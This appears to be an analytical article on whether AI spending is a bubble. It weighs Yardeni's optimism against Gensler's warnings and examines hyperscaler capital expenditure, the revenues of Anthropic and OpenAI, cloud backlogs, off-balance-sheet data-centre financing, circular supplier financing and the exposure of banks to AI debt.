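### When everyone says "bubble"

"If everyone is convinced that AI is a bubble, it probably isn't," Yardeni replied to Gensler, as CryptoPotato reports. He has long believed this, and in *Peak Fear?*, Yardeni (2026) argued that too much optimism tends to be bad for share prices and too much pessimism good for them. This makes some sense, because nervous investors hold cash that they can spend on shares later, while a market full of optimists has few new buyers.

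But bubbles have formed despite loud warnings. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, spoke of "irrational exuberance" on 5 December 1996. The Big Picture's *Rational Exuberance?* (2025) reports that the S&P 500 went on to gain 88.6% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 gained 454.5%, and takes this as evidence that nobody can identify a bubble in real time. The gains are good evidence that warnings come too early, but they don't support Yardeni's claim, because the dot-com crash came anyway. An investor who had treated years of warnings as proof of safety would have lost a lot of money.

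The column *Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting?* describes a study by researchers at Cambridge University and London Business School that tests the question over a much longer period. The researchers used language models to read 795,964 articles that the Economist published over 170 years. On average, the articles implied a 20% chance of a major market collapse within six months, while collapses followed about 5.7% of the time. Financial journalists therefore do overstate the risk, but unusually intense warnings tended to come before lower returns, especially on the Nasdaq, over the next one and two years. The dot-com crash probably accounts for part of that result, as the column acknowledges, but if there is a pattern, it is evidence against Yardeni's view.

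Not everyone is convinced, either. Warnings were common, and a year earlier Mint's *How markets could topple the global economy* had said that a crash would be among the most predicted in history. But in early November traders on the betting site Polymarket put the chance of the AI bubble bursting by the end of June 2027 at only 23%. Klement (2026), in *What the last two bubbles tell us about the AI boom*, found Wall Street analysts overwhelmingly positive about AI shares, as they had been about the market at the peak of the 1990s boom and just before the 2008 crisis. The analysts' earnings forecasts make AI shares look cheap.

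### The cure and the pillar

On 23 November, Yardeni's firm said it expected no recession because consumers are spending, companies are investing in AI and the federal government is running a large deficit. Consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 2.8% after inflation in the second and third quarters, and the deficit reached $2 trillion in fiscal year 2026. Yardeni also expects retiring baby boomers to keep spending because he estimates their net worth at about $100 trillion.

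AI investment therefore has to slow enough to prevent a glut while still supporting the economy. It can do both if it keeps rising, but less steeply. But *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) cites projections that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle will invest $1 trillion in 2027 and in each year after that to 2030. Level spending adds almost nothing to growth, so if those round numbers are about right, Yardeni will lose one of his three supports in 2028, the year of Gensler's deadline, even without further speed bumps.

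Some things would soften a slowdown. Part of any cut would fall on imported chips rather than American output. Economists at Oxford Economics, whom Ma also quotes, think a less frantic buildout would ease inflation and some of the pressure on long-term interest rates. Hyperscalers would keep more of their cash, which Yardeni calls "a bullish story", though that would help their shareholders more than the builders and chipmakers who lose the work.

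The other two supports have limits as well. Baby boomers hold part of their wealth in shares, so a slump in AI shares would make them poorer. A deficit that stays at $2 trillion keeps government spending high without adding much to growth. Employers also cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add 85,000. Yardeni blamed a shortage of workers rather than weak demand. The unemployment rate did slip to 4.0% as the labour force shrank, but one month of data isn't enough to tell whether he is right.

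Yardeni's firm also compared the November fall in valuations with those of 2018 and 2022, when investors feared recessions that never came. Two days later Yardeni (2026), in *A Thanksgiving Serving Of Economic Optimism*, gave the years as 2018 and 2020, presumably by mistake, since the US did have a short, deep recession in early 2020. In the same note he called the fear of an AI recession "a plausible concern" and conceded that falling valuations have often anticipated recessions while analysts were slow to cut their earnings estimates. His firm took comfort from the fact that analysts were still raising their estimates in November, but this lag makes that less reassuring.

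### An optimist's record

Yardeni is usually optimistic. His "Roaring 2020s" scenario has the S&P 500 reaching 10,000 by the end of 2029, and he kept to it on 5 December, when the index was at about 7,300. *The AI-Led Pullback* compares today's fears with "the most widely anticipated recession of all time", which many forecasters had expected for most of four years but which did not happen. That is a fair point against confident pessimists. But recessions are rare, so a forecaster who never predicts one will be right in most years.

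Yardeni's calls on share prices in 2026 were mixed. On 18 August he raised his year-end target for the S&P 500 from 8,250 to 8,400 and played down talk of a bubble, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ed Yardeni Downplays AI Bubble Concerns*. By his own contrarian rule he should have been cautious, because a survey he follows had nearly four optimists for every pessimist that week. On 15 September, three weeks before the market peaked, he did advise caution and cut the target to 7,900.

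He then turned hopeful too soon. "I think the beware period is over," he said on 6 November, but the index fell for another two weeks. On 21 November he cut his target again, to 7,500, and said the market had reached its low the day before. Yardeni (2026) noted in *Tug-of-War* that it had risen 7.1% by 1 December. His call was partly lucky, since the rebound began with the news that Jensen Huang was returning to Nvidia. At the low the S&P 500 was 11.6% below its peak, a modest fall that fits Yardeni's picture of a slow leak. Chip shares fit it much less well, since their main index was still 45% below its high at the start of December.

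## Can revenue catch up with the spending?

Gensler's case starts from the gap between what companies spend on AI and what they earn from it. The size of that gap depends a good deal on what one counts, and few people who quote $800 billion a year say what that figure includes.

### What the $800 billion covers

The companies' forecasts are close to Bank of America's estimate of about $795 billion for the five biggest spenders in 2026. According to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), a German survey of company forecasts, Amazon plans to spend $220 billion, Alphabet about $200 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta about $140 billion. Those four total $730 billion, and Oracle brings the total to about $820 billion. SpaceX and two neoclouds, CoreWeave and Nebius, would add $150 billion.

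These are worldwide totals for whole companies, so they include data centres outside the US and some spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July that most of its $220 billion would go to AI. So $800 billion probably overstates what the five companies spend on AI, but it also omits enough spending by other builders to be a fair round number for the world. It is probably too high for the US alone.

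Spending is also rising. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $207 billion in the third quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier, and planned to spend $232 billion in the fourth, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites Financial Times figures. At the fourth-quarter rate, the four companies would spend $928 billion a year. Amazon and Alphabet both expect to spend considerably more in 2027. Microsoft spent less than planned in the third quarter, but CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* reports that the company blamed late deliveries and had not changed its plans. Oracle expects its spending to peak this financial year and next.

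Gensler's claim that big technology companies spend five times as much as they did three years ago is close to the truth. In the year to September 2023, Amazon took in $71.7 billion from its operations and had $21.4 billion left after investment, so it invested about $50 billion. It plans to invest 4.4 times as much in 2026. The four companies' combined spending would reach five times its earlier level if the other three together grew slightly more than fivefold, which is plausible, since Alphabet's forecast for 2025 was only $91 billion to $93 billion.

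### What AI earns

The table below shows each company's spending alongside its cloud business, which rents out computing power and software. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital expenditure. The figures come mainly from Meta's own release (2026), CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* for Alphabet, and Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out* (2026) for Amazon.

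| Third quarter of 2026 | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Cloud revenue | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $77.3 billion | −$33.5 billion | $46.0 billion | 39% |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $30.7 billion | 103% |
| Microsoft (Azure) | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion | $33.2 billion | 48% |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | n/a | n/a |

The three cloud businesses earn about $440 billion a year at this pace, but much of that comes from ordinary computing, such as storage and databases. Amazon said in July that its AI cloud business had passed $25 billion a year, about a seventh of the revenue of its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

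Adding cloud revenue to the revenue of AI developers, or labs, would also count some money twice. When a customer pays Anthropic for Claude, Anthropic passes much of the payment on to the clouds that run it, and they count that money as revenue too. Anthropic's filings imply that it spent about 58 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter. The cleanest measure is therefore what customers pay the labs, plus the clouds' revenue from other AI products.

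Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, or about $68 billion annualised, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). OpenAI calculates this by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, so it measures current pace rather than money already received. Together, the two labs' annualised revenue is about $118 billion.

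Other AI sales are harder to estimate. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that investors had earlier put OpenAI's figure at $70 billion because they included sales through cloud partners, which Anthropic counts and OpenAI does not. That suggests roughly $20 billion more in sales. Amazon's AI cloud may earn another $15 billion from customers other than the two labs. Microsoft and Google also sell their own AI products, so a rough guess is that all AI sales might total $150 billion to $200 billion a year. This excludes the advertising that AI helps Meta sell. Meta's revenue rose 26% in a year, but nobody outside the company can say how much of that was due to AI.

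In May, Gensler put AI revenue at an eighth to a tenth of spending. Here is how that ratio looks on the newer figures:

| AI revenue in a year | Spending in a year | Revenue as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs, calendar 2026: about $85 billion | $800 billion | between a ninth and a tenth |
| Both labs, latest pace: about $118 billion | $800 billion | about a seventh |
| Both labs, latest pace: about $118 billion | $928 billion, the big four's fourth-quarter pace | about an eighth |
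| All AI sales, rough guess: $150–200 billion | $800 billion | a fifth to a quarter |

The first row assumes that Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue only matches its third-quarter revenue, and it uses the $35 billion estimate of OpenAI's 2026 revenue from Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026). Gensler's ratio still holds if one counts only the labs and compares like with like, but it is too pessimistic if one counts everything. Both revenue and spending have grown very quickly since the spring.

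### How much revenue would be enough

Since data centres earn money for several years, a made-up example gives a better idea than Gensler's ratio of how much revenue one year's building needs. Suppose that $480 billion of the $800 billion goes on equipment that lasts 5 years and $320 billion on buildings that last 20, and that investors want a return of 10% a year. The fixed yearly charge that repays a cost over *n* years at a return of *r* is the same as for a mortgage:

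yearly charge = cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

This gives about $127 billion for the equipment and $38 billion for the buildings, which total about $164 billion when added before rounding. The owners also have to pay for electricity, staff and repairs. If they keep 60% of their revenue after those costs, they need $164 billion ÷ 0.6, or about $274 billion a year.

The result changes a lot with the life of the chips and the share of revenue that the owners keep:

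| Life of equipment | Owners keep 40% | Owners keep 60% | Owners keep 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $577 billion | $384 billion | $288 billion |
| 5 years | $411 billion | $274 billion | $205 billion |
| 8 years | $319 billion | $213 billion | $159 billion |

The 60% is realistic for at least one company. Primary Ignition's *CoreWeave’s Revenue Backlog of $104B Drives a 14% Stock Surge* (2026) gives CoreWeave's margin before interest, tax and depreciation as 59% in the second quarter, after some adjustments by the company. After subtracting depreciation, the yearly loss in its equipment's value, CoreWeave had only 5% left before paying interest. Some of its sites are new and not yet earning fully, but the drop shows how much its profit depends on how long the chips last.

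CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, said that older chips were renting for at least as much as they had years ago. If that continues, five years is too cautious an estimate of a chip's useful life. But Intrator has an interest in saying so, and today's rents reflect a shortage. A chip that still works after five years may earn very little if newer chips do the same job with less electricity.

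The example may favor the industry by assuming that too little of the spending goes on equipment. Alphabet said in October 2025 that about 60% of its capital expenditure went on servers, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet Sales Beat Estimates On Google Cloud Unit Growth*, but part of the rest went on networking equipment, which also wears out or becomes outdated. At Microsoft, assets with fairly short lives made up 75% of the latest quarter's spending, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft опубликовала квартальный отчёт*. If equipment's share is raised to 75%, the example needs $303 billion a year.

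These figures cover only one year's building. If companies spent $800 billion every year from 2026 to 2030, they would need about $1.4 trillion in annual revenue by the end of that period. That revenue would have to reach the owners of the data centres. A lab that rents from them has to charge its own customers more than the rent, because it also has to pay researchers and salespeople.

On the example's assumptions, the past year's growth in cloud revenue roughly covers the AI investment made in 2025. Gensler put that investment at $400 billion, half the amount in the example, so it would need about $137 billion a year in revenue. The quarterly revenue of AWS, Azure and Google Cloud rose by about $39 billion over the past year, which is $157 billion a year. The comparison is loose because some of the growth came from ordinary computing, and Google's cloud revenue now includes sales of its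 own AI chips to customers.

AWS, Azure and Google Cloud would have to add about $274 billion in revenue to cover what they are building in 2026. They would add about $264 billion in the next year if Azure and Google Cloud kept growing at their current rates and AWS grew by 40%, the rate Jassy expects for both 2027 and 2028. Most of the uncertainty is about Google, which would have to double its cloud business again.

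### Is demand levelling off?

Optimists say that cloud companies could sell more computing if they had more capacity. Anthropic said in its IPO filing that its customers want more computing than it can supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The Decoder's *Nearly half of Microsoft's commercial contract backlog is tied to OpenAI* reports that Microsoft was rationing its chips in January, serving its own products and researchers before its cloud customers. Microsoft also said that month that customers had already contracted for most of its GPUs for their whole useful life. The data centres are evidently in use, although Gensler's comparison with Boston's laboratories might suggest that they are standing empty.

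Selling AI is also profitable before the cost of research. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. After marketing and the fees it pays to partners, it kept 66 cents. Most of its computing went to training new models, research and its own use of Claude. Anthropic could in theory cut that work in a bad year, but its rivals would soon have better models.

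The signs of a plateau are newer and less certain. Anthropic's revenue rose by $6.9 billion from the first quarter to the second and by $5.4 billion from the second to the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) calls the slowdown modest and suggests that growth may soon pick up again or that demand for Claude may be nearly saturated. The shortage of computing power is a third possible explanation, and a more encouraging one for optimists, because new data centres would relieve it.

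OpenAI's revenue did not grow in October or November, and it ended November nearly 20% below the company's internal forecast. The Wall Street Journal's sources mostly blamed the lukewarm reception of its GPT-6.2 model. Freedom Bunker, citing a chart in the Journal, adds that OpenAI's share of business spending, measured against Anthropic's, rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% after the launch of GPT-6 in September and has since fallen to the mid-30s. If so, many customers switched suppliers rather than giving up on AI. Anthropic's fourth-quarter results should show whether it gained what OpenAI lost. If both companies stalled, that would support Gensler's argument, which depends on revenue reaching a plateau.

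### Orders, and who placed them

The optimists also point to signed contracts. *Revenue Backlog vs RPO* (Sean, 2026) defines a company's backlog as the total future revenue that customers have committed to under contract. The investment bank Jefferies put the main hyperscalers' backlog at $2.34 trillion at the end of June, nearly triple the figure a year earlier, according to Business Today's *Who is really paying for the AI boom?* (2026). CoreWeave's backlog of $132.5 billion brings the total to about $2.5 trillion. Some of this is counted twice, because hyperscalers rent capacity from other clouds to serve their own customers.

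Spread evenly over five years, $2.5 trillion would bring in $500 billion a year, which in the example would pay for nearly two years of building. But a cloud company earns the money only as it delivers the computing, so it has to build first. Microsoft's backlog has also stopped growing, and was $677 billion in September and $678 billion in June. Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026) reports that the value of new contracts fell 12% from a year earlier.

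The bigger weakness is that two customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, placed so much of the orders. Jefferies estimates that they account for 45 to 50% of Amazon's backlog, 40% of Google's and 30 to 40% of Microsoft's. The Microsoft estimate may be low, since Microsoft said in January that OpenAI alone made up 45%. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts only contracts for AI computing and finds that the two labs signed nearly nine-tenths of them by value. It counts each contract at its maximum value, so the firm commitments are smaller.

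Anthropic has long-term commitments of $900.9 billion and must spend about half of that by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). That is about $110 billion a year from 2027 through 2030. OpenAI has committed to spend about $750 billion by the end of the decade, or nearly $190 billion a year over the same four years. Their combined computing bill would average about $300 billion a year, two and a half times their present revenue, and they have other costs. OpenAI expects its revenue to triple in 2027, to about $105 billion, which would still be far less than its average annual computing bill.

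The labs have a lot of cash. Anthropic held about $132 billion at the end of June and has since raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public. OpenAI had more than $130 billion at the end of September. This cash would cover the average annual bill for a little over a year. It could last longer, because the bills will probably start low and rise as suppliers deliver the computing. A shortfall is therefore more likely late in the decade than next year, unless the labs' losses grow or suppliers deliver sooner.

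If revenue disappoints, the labs can get out of some contracts but not others. Anthropic can leave its deal with SpaceX from 2027 with 90 days' notice (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*). But it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). AIStockWire found no published cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contracts. A contract that the customer can cancel gives the cloud company little assurance of revenue, and even a binding contract is safer only while the customer has money to pay.

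Anthropic is committed to long contracts with cloud providers, but many of its own customers can reduce or stop their spending at any time. Five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The contracts in the cloud providers' backlogs therefore depend on a good deal of revenue that could disappear within months.

### Amazon: record margins and no spare cash

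Amazon's profits are rising, but it is spending more cash than its operations bring in. In the third quarter its operating profit rose 61% to $28.1 billion, and its operating margin was its highest ever, according to Financial Express' *Amazon Q3 operating income jumps 61% to $28.1 billion* (2026). Over 12 months its operations brought in $168.3 billion, 29% more than the year before. But it invested about $211 billion, so its free cash flow fell to minus $42.4 billion from $14.8 billion a year earlier.

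Profit and cash can move in opposite directions because a company pays for a server at once but deducts the cost from profit over the server's expected life. Amazon has therefore not yet deducted most of the cost of this year's building from its profits. These deductions, called depreciation, will rise in the next few years, and margins will fall unless revenue rises with them.

Jassy's forecast would be just about enough. If Amazon spent all of its $220 billion on AWS, the example would require about $75 billion of extra revenue a year. AWS's revenue is now $184 billion a year, and 40% growth would add $74 billion. A second year of 40% growth would add about $103 billion, which could support about $300 billion of investment in 2027. Jassy also said that AWS could reach $1 trillion of revenue in as little as five years, which would take growth of about 40% a year.

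But Amazon's growth increasingly depends on the labs. Jefferies estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic provided 6% of AWS's revenue in the second quarter and expected 12 to 18% in the third. That would be $5.5 billion to $8.3 billion, while AWS's quarterly revenue grew by $13 billion from a year earlier. Without the labs, AWS would still be growing, but by far less than 40%.

Amazon's free cash flow has been negative before. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow* (2026) notes that it was minus $23.5 billion in the year to June 2022. Fifteen months later, the 12-month figure had recovered to $21.4 billion. This time Jassy has told investors to expect "meaningfully more" capital spending in 2027, so a similar recovery would have to come almost entirely from higher revenue.

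The other giants are in a similar position, apart from Microsoft, which expects its free cash flow to stay positive for the rest of its financial year. Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter, for the first time in its 22 years as a public company. A $5.2 billion payment for an old European fine made its third quarter look worse than it was. Meta's free cash flow turned negative in the third quarter. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) quotes an analyst who expected in September that the four companies would spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses would bring in. If his period starts in 2026, his estimate of the spending already looks low. The companies can cover a gap of that size by using savings, selling shares or borrowing.

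## How much is borrowed, and who would bear the losses?

The Federal Reserve gave the best public count of AI borrowing in its Financial Stability Report of 13 November 2026, three days before Gensler's interview appeared. It was the first of the Fed's twice-yearly reports to assess the financing of AI infrastructure separately, according to UA.News' *US Federal Reserve finds over $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet AI obligations*.

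### What the Fed counted

Between January and October 2026 companies issued more than $680 billion of debt for "advanced computing", which mainly means AI data centres and the equipment inside them. In the whole of 2023 they had issued $130 billion, as EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports. Such borrowing also grew from less than 6% to about 31% of the investment-grade debt that non-financial companies issue. (Investment-grade debt is debt that rating agencies judge to carry a relatively low risk of default.)

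The Fed put the outstanding public debt for AI infrastructure at more than $1.1 trillion. The total is higher because investment funds and insurers also lend privately. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) explains that the $680 billion figure includes securities that companies sell only to large institutions but omits placements they arrange directly with a few lenders, which are the loans outsiders know least about.

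Most of this borrowing is recent. The hyperscalers issued just over $100 billion of bonds in 2025, more than three times their average for the previous five years, according to Eufinger and Sakasai's *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk* (2026). Morgan Stanley counted $236 billion of AI-related debt worldwide in the first five months of 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Global AI debt issuance to top $500 billion in 2026* (2026). Even allowing for different definitions, a large part of the Fed's $680 billion must have come after Gensler's May interview with EconoFact, which fits the idea that debt changed his mind. Fed staff had not been very worried in February either, according to Ma's *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt* (2026).

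The Fed's main figures measure different things and overlap, so they don't add up to a single total:

| Measure | Amount | Whose obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Computing-related debt issued in 2026, to October | over $680 billion | All borrowers |
| Public debt outstanding for AI infrastructure | over $1.1 trillion | All borrowers |
| Debt on the balance sheet | about $800 billion | Seven large companies, for all purposes |
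| Leases that have not yet begun | about $1 trillion | The same seven |
| Guarantees and contract commitments | over $2 trillion | The same seven |
| Exposure of the largest US banks | nearly $1 trillion | Many of the above, plus utilities and lending funds |

The seven companies are Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Accounts of their own debt differ. EconoTimes writes that it had passed $800 billion by the second quarter, but Fed governor Michael Barr said on 16 November that it "is expected to exceed $800 billion before year's end". *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (Richter, 2026) quotes his speech at length. Barr's account is safer to rely on, because he sits on the board that publishes the report and we have his own words. By his account, the debt was still a little under $800 billion in mid-November.

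A larger disagreement is over what the $3 trillion in most headlines covers. Schroeder (2026), in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*, includes the companies' debt, while Barr uses the figure for off-balance-sheet obligations alone. Barr's usage fits the figures better, because the leases, guarantees and commitments already come to about $3 trillion, and adding the debt would bring the total close to $4 trillion. The Bank of England's estimate of hyperscalers' potential exposure, which does include debt, is just over $4 trillion.

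The $3 trillion measures obligations, not expected losses. It adds up payments due over many years without discounting them, although a company can cover a dollar due in 2040 by setting aside much less than a dollar today. If the companies owed their $1 trillion of future rent in equal parts over 15 years, for example, they could cover it by investing about $650 billion today at 6%. The total also counts guarantees at their maximum and includes contracts for electricity that the companies will probably need.

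But these commitments are growing quickly. The rating agency Moody's counted $662 billion of leases not yet begun at the top five US hyperscalers at the end of 2025, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). By mid-2026, the seven companies on the Fed's list had around $1 trillion of them. That list includes two companies that are not hyperscalers, Nvidia and Broadcom, but they are unlikely to explain most of the increase.

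### Why $680 billion is not the borrowed share

It is a mistake to divide $680 billion of debt by $800 billion of capital expenditure and conclude that lenders are paying for 85% of the boom. Readers could make the same mistake with Morgan Stanley's June forecast, which gives $570 billion of debt alongside $700 billion of spending by four hyperscalers.

But the debt figure includes borrowing by neoclouds and data-centre developers, whose spending is not in the $800 billion. Some companies also borrow to repay old loans, which pays for no new data centres. Others borrow in advance, so a bond sold in October 2026 may pay for chips that arrive in 2027. All of this makes the borrowed share of spending look too high, while the private loans that the Fed's figure omits make it look too low.

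The companies' cash flows are a better guide. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta brought in roughly $183 billion from their operations, about an eighth less than they invested. Microsoft had a surplus, but the others can't spend it, so it is fairer to add up the shortfalls of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. These came to $45 billion, or about a fifth of the four companies' investment. The three may have borrowed more than that to pay dividends or build up cash.

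Smaller companies depend on lenders far more than the giants do. The economists Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh and Zijin Su modelled an AI expansion in which debt pays for nearly 60% of the cost, according to Market Business News' *AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread* (2026). That share comes from a model rather than a count of real projects. A reasonable guess is that debt pays for between a fifth and three-fifths of the cost across the whole industry, depending heavily on how one counts the data centres that other companies build for the giants to rent.

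### A data centre on someone else's books

A hyperscaler that borrows to build a data centre has to show the debt on its balance sheet. If it rents the data centre from a separate company, it can often avoid this. The BIS (the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own) describes a common arrangement, which works roughly as follows:

1. Outside investors, often private credit funds, set up a company to own the data centre. The hyperscaler usually takes a minority stake.

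2. The new company borrows from insurers, funds and other lenders, and builds.

3. The hyperscaler signs a lease, or promises to buy the computing power, and may add a guarantee.

4. The company uses the hyperscaler's payments to repay its lenders.

The money moves like this:

> To build: lenders and owners → separate company → data centre
>
> To repay: hyperscaler → rent → separate company → lenders
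>
> If the site loses too much value: hyperscaler → guarantee payment → separate company → lenders

The hyperscaler's promises let the separate company borrow on better terms than it could get alone. A BIS note quoted in Insurance Journal (2026) calls this "shadow borrowing" because the obligations are economically similar to debt.

In October 2025 Meta announced a $27 billion joint venture for its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana with funds managed by the private credit firm Blue Owl. The funds own 80% and Meta owns 20%. Meta's first lease lasts only four years, though Meta can extend it. Lenders would not normally finance such an expensive site on so short a lease, so Meta guaranteed part of the site's value in case it leaves within the first 16 years. The guarantee could cost Meta up to $28 billion, according to Shaping Tomorrow, or about as much as the whole project.

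If Meta did not need Hyperion but stayed, it would bear the loss by paying rent for computing power it could not use. The outcome is more complicated if a tenant leaves. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, using $2 billion from its owners and $8 billion from lenders. The tenant guarantees that the site will be worth at least $7 billion, but leaves before the company has repaid any of the debt, and the site sells for $4 billion.

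| Who loses | With the guarantee | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Former tenant | $3 billion | nothing |
| Lenders | $1 billion | $4 billion |

The owners lose their money first, because the lenders have first claim on whatever the site fetches. Under its guarantee, the large company then covers the next $3 billion of losses, and the lenders bear any that remain. A tenant that is also a part-owner, as Meta is at Hyperion, bears part of the owners' loss too.

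This protection depends on whether the company that provides it can pay. Some data centres rely on payments from an AI lab, and a lab that ran short of money could miss payments at several sites at once. A bank with loans to five such sites would in effect have made one large loan to the lab, though it might think it had spread its risk. Van Nieuwerburgh and Su tested a scenario in which AI proved less productive than hoped, and found that private losses were roughly 30% lower if missed payments did not spread between key firms. They did not estimate how likely the scenario was. They also found that owners had put substantial money of their own into existing projects, which would absorb losses before the lenders did.

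### When the supplier funds the customer

Circular financing starts with a supplier that wants to sell more chips or computing power than its customers can afford. It usually works like this:

1. The supplier buys shares in a customer, lends to it or guarantees its loans.

2. The customer spends the money, often with much larger sums from other investors, on the supplier's products.

3. The supplier reports higher sales and the customer grows, which helps both of them attract more investment.

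> Supplier → investment → customer → payment for chips or computing → supplier

Hyperscalers and GPU makers have put more than $100 billion into the shares of AI labs and cloud start-ups, according to Barr. Anthropic, for example, planned to raise $26 billion from its biggest suppliers. That would cover less than a tenth of its $276 billion of binding commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The rest has to come from customers and other investors.

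That limits how misleading these deals can be. Suppliers' investments of $100 billion would cover about four months of the computing bills that Anthropic and OpenAI together face from 2027. Circular financing can help a customer grow, but it can't keep that customer going for long if it has too few paying users.

If Anthropic failed, its shareholders would lose first, including the suppliers that had invested in it and members of the public who bought shares in November. The cloud companies would then lose a second time, because Anthropic would no longer be renting their data centres. They would bear this loss even if they had not signed a guarantee.

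Suppliers also help customers borrow. Weak companies that cannot easily sell more bonds are borrowing against their chips or data centres instead, often with a stronger company guaranteeing the resale value. Capital Ethiopia (2026) describes Nvidia as a "backstop" for neoclouds, allowing firms with little capital to borrow privately on attractive terms. Lenders need protection because the chips may lose their value well before the borrower repays the loan.

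In another invented example, a chip maker invests $10 billion in a neocloud and is its only shareholder. The neocloud borrows $20 billion and spends all $30 billion on the chip maker's GPUs. The chip maker guarantees the lenders that the GPUs will sell for at least $14 billion. The neocloud then fails, and the GPUs sell for $8 billion. The chip maker loses its $10 billion investment and pays another $6 billion under the guarantee, and the lenders lose the remaining $6 billion of their loan.

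Even after losing $16 billion, the chip maker is still $6.5 billion ahead if the $30 billion of chips it sold cost a quarter of that to make, roughly Nvidia's proportion in recent years. The greater damage comes afterwards, when the neocloud does not place another order and other customers can buy its old GPUs cheaply.

Such guarantees are also least reliable when demand for computing falls everywhere. Used chips lose value fastest then, so many lenders claim on their guarantees at once, while the chip maker's own sales are falling.

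### Can the giants take the losses?

The Fed said the largest companies in these arrangements might absorb losses from weaker ones, which would limit the damage to the financial system. But it also said their exposure could be "substantially larger" than the debts on their balance sheets suggest, Schroeder reports. Both can be true, and the outcome depends on whether the largest companies have enough cash to cover the losses.

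Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta probably have enough money to meet their off-balance-sheet obligations. At the third quarter's rate, their operations bring in about $730 billion a year. They and three other companies have $3 trillion of these obligations between them. Even if the four had to pay all of it, spread evenly over ten years, they would pay $300 billion a year, and they would not have to pay every guarantee in full. They could also stop building, which would save them more than $800 billion a year at their present pace.

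Oracle is in a weaker position. It has about $125 billion of debt, according to AFP's *Massive AI borrowing binge rattles US markets, investors* (2026). Mint's *The AI bond bonanza could be a big problem* (2026) reports that insuring an Oracle bond against default cost 2.13% of its face value annually, up from 0.43% a year earlier, while insuring an Alphabet bond cost 0.56%. If bondholders would recover 40 cents on the dollar in a default, a common assumption, the price of insuring Oracle's bonds implies about a 16% chance of default over five years. The real chance is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance also charge for taking the risk.

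Investors have become warier of the other giants too. The extra yield over a ten-year Treasury on hyperscalers' bonds maturing in 2035 rose from 0.44 to 1.05 percentage points in a year. That is still fairly low, but the rise is larger than Yardeni's account of stable borrowing costs in October would suggest.

The first reading therefore seems mostly right about the lenders, but others could still lose money. A hyperscaler that had to pay for empty data centres would probably build fewer new ones, and builders and chip makers would lose that work even if no lender lost money.

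### Banks, insurers and private credit

The largest US banks have nearly $1 trillion in loans and other commitments to big technology companies, data-centre developers, the separate companies that own data centres, private credit vehicles and utilities. Some of these borrowers are very safe. If the banks lost a tenth of the total, which would be very bad for such a mixed group, they would lose about $100 billion. In the Fed's 2025 stress test, 22 large banks stayed above their minimum capital requirements despite more than $550 billion of hypothetical losses. An AI bust would also cause other losses, but losses on AI loans alone look unlikely to make the banks fail.

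Investors outside the banks hold much of the riskier debt. EconoTimes lists life insurers, high-yield bond funds (which buy the debt of weaker companies) and business development companies (investment funds that mostly lend to smaller businesses). Members of an advisory panel told the New York Fed (2026) in May that private credit was playing a growing role in lending to data centres. These investors can take losses without causing a run on a bank, but the losses still fall on people with pensions, insurance policies and shares in the funds.

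The BIS warned that banks provide credit lines to off-balance-sheet vehicles, which could draw on those lines when other lenders pull back. A bank that had avoided risky data-centre loans could then end up lending to the same projects in a crisis.

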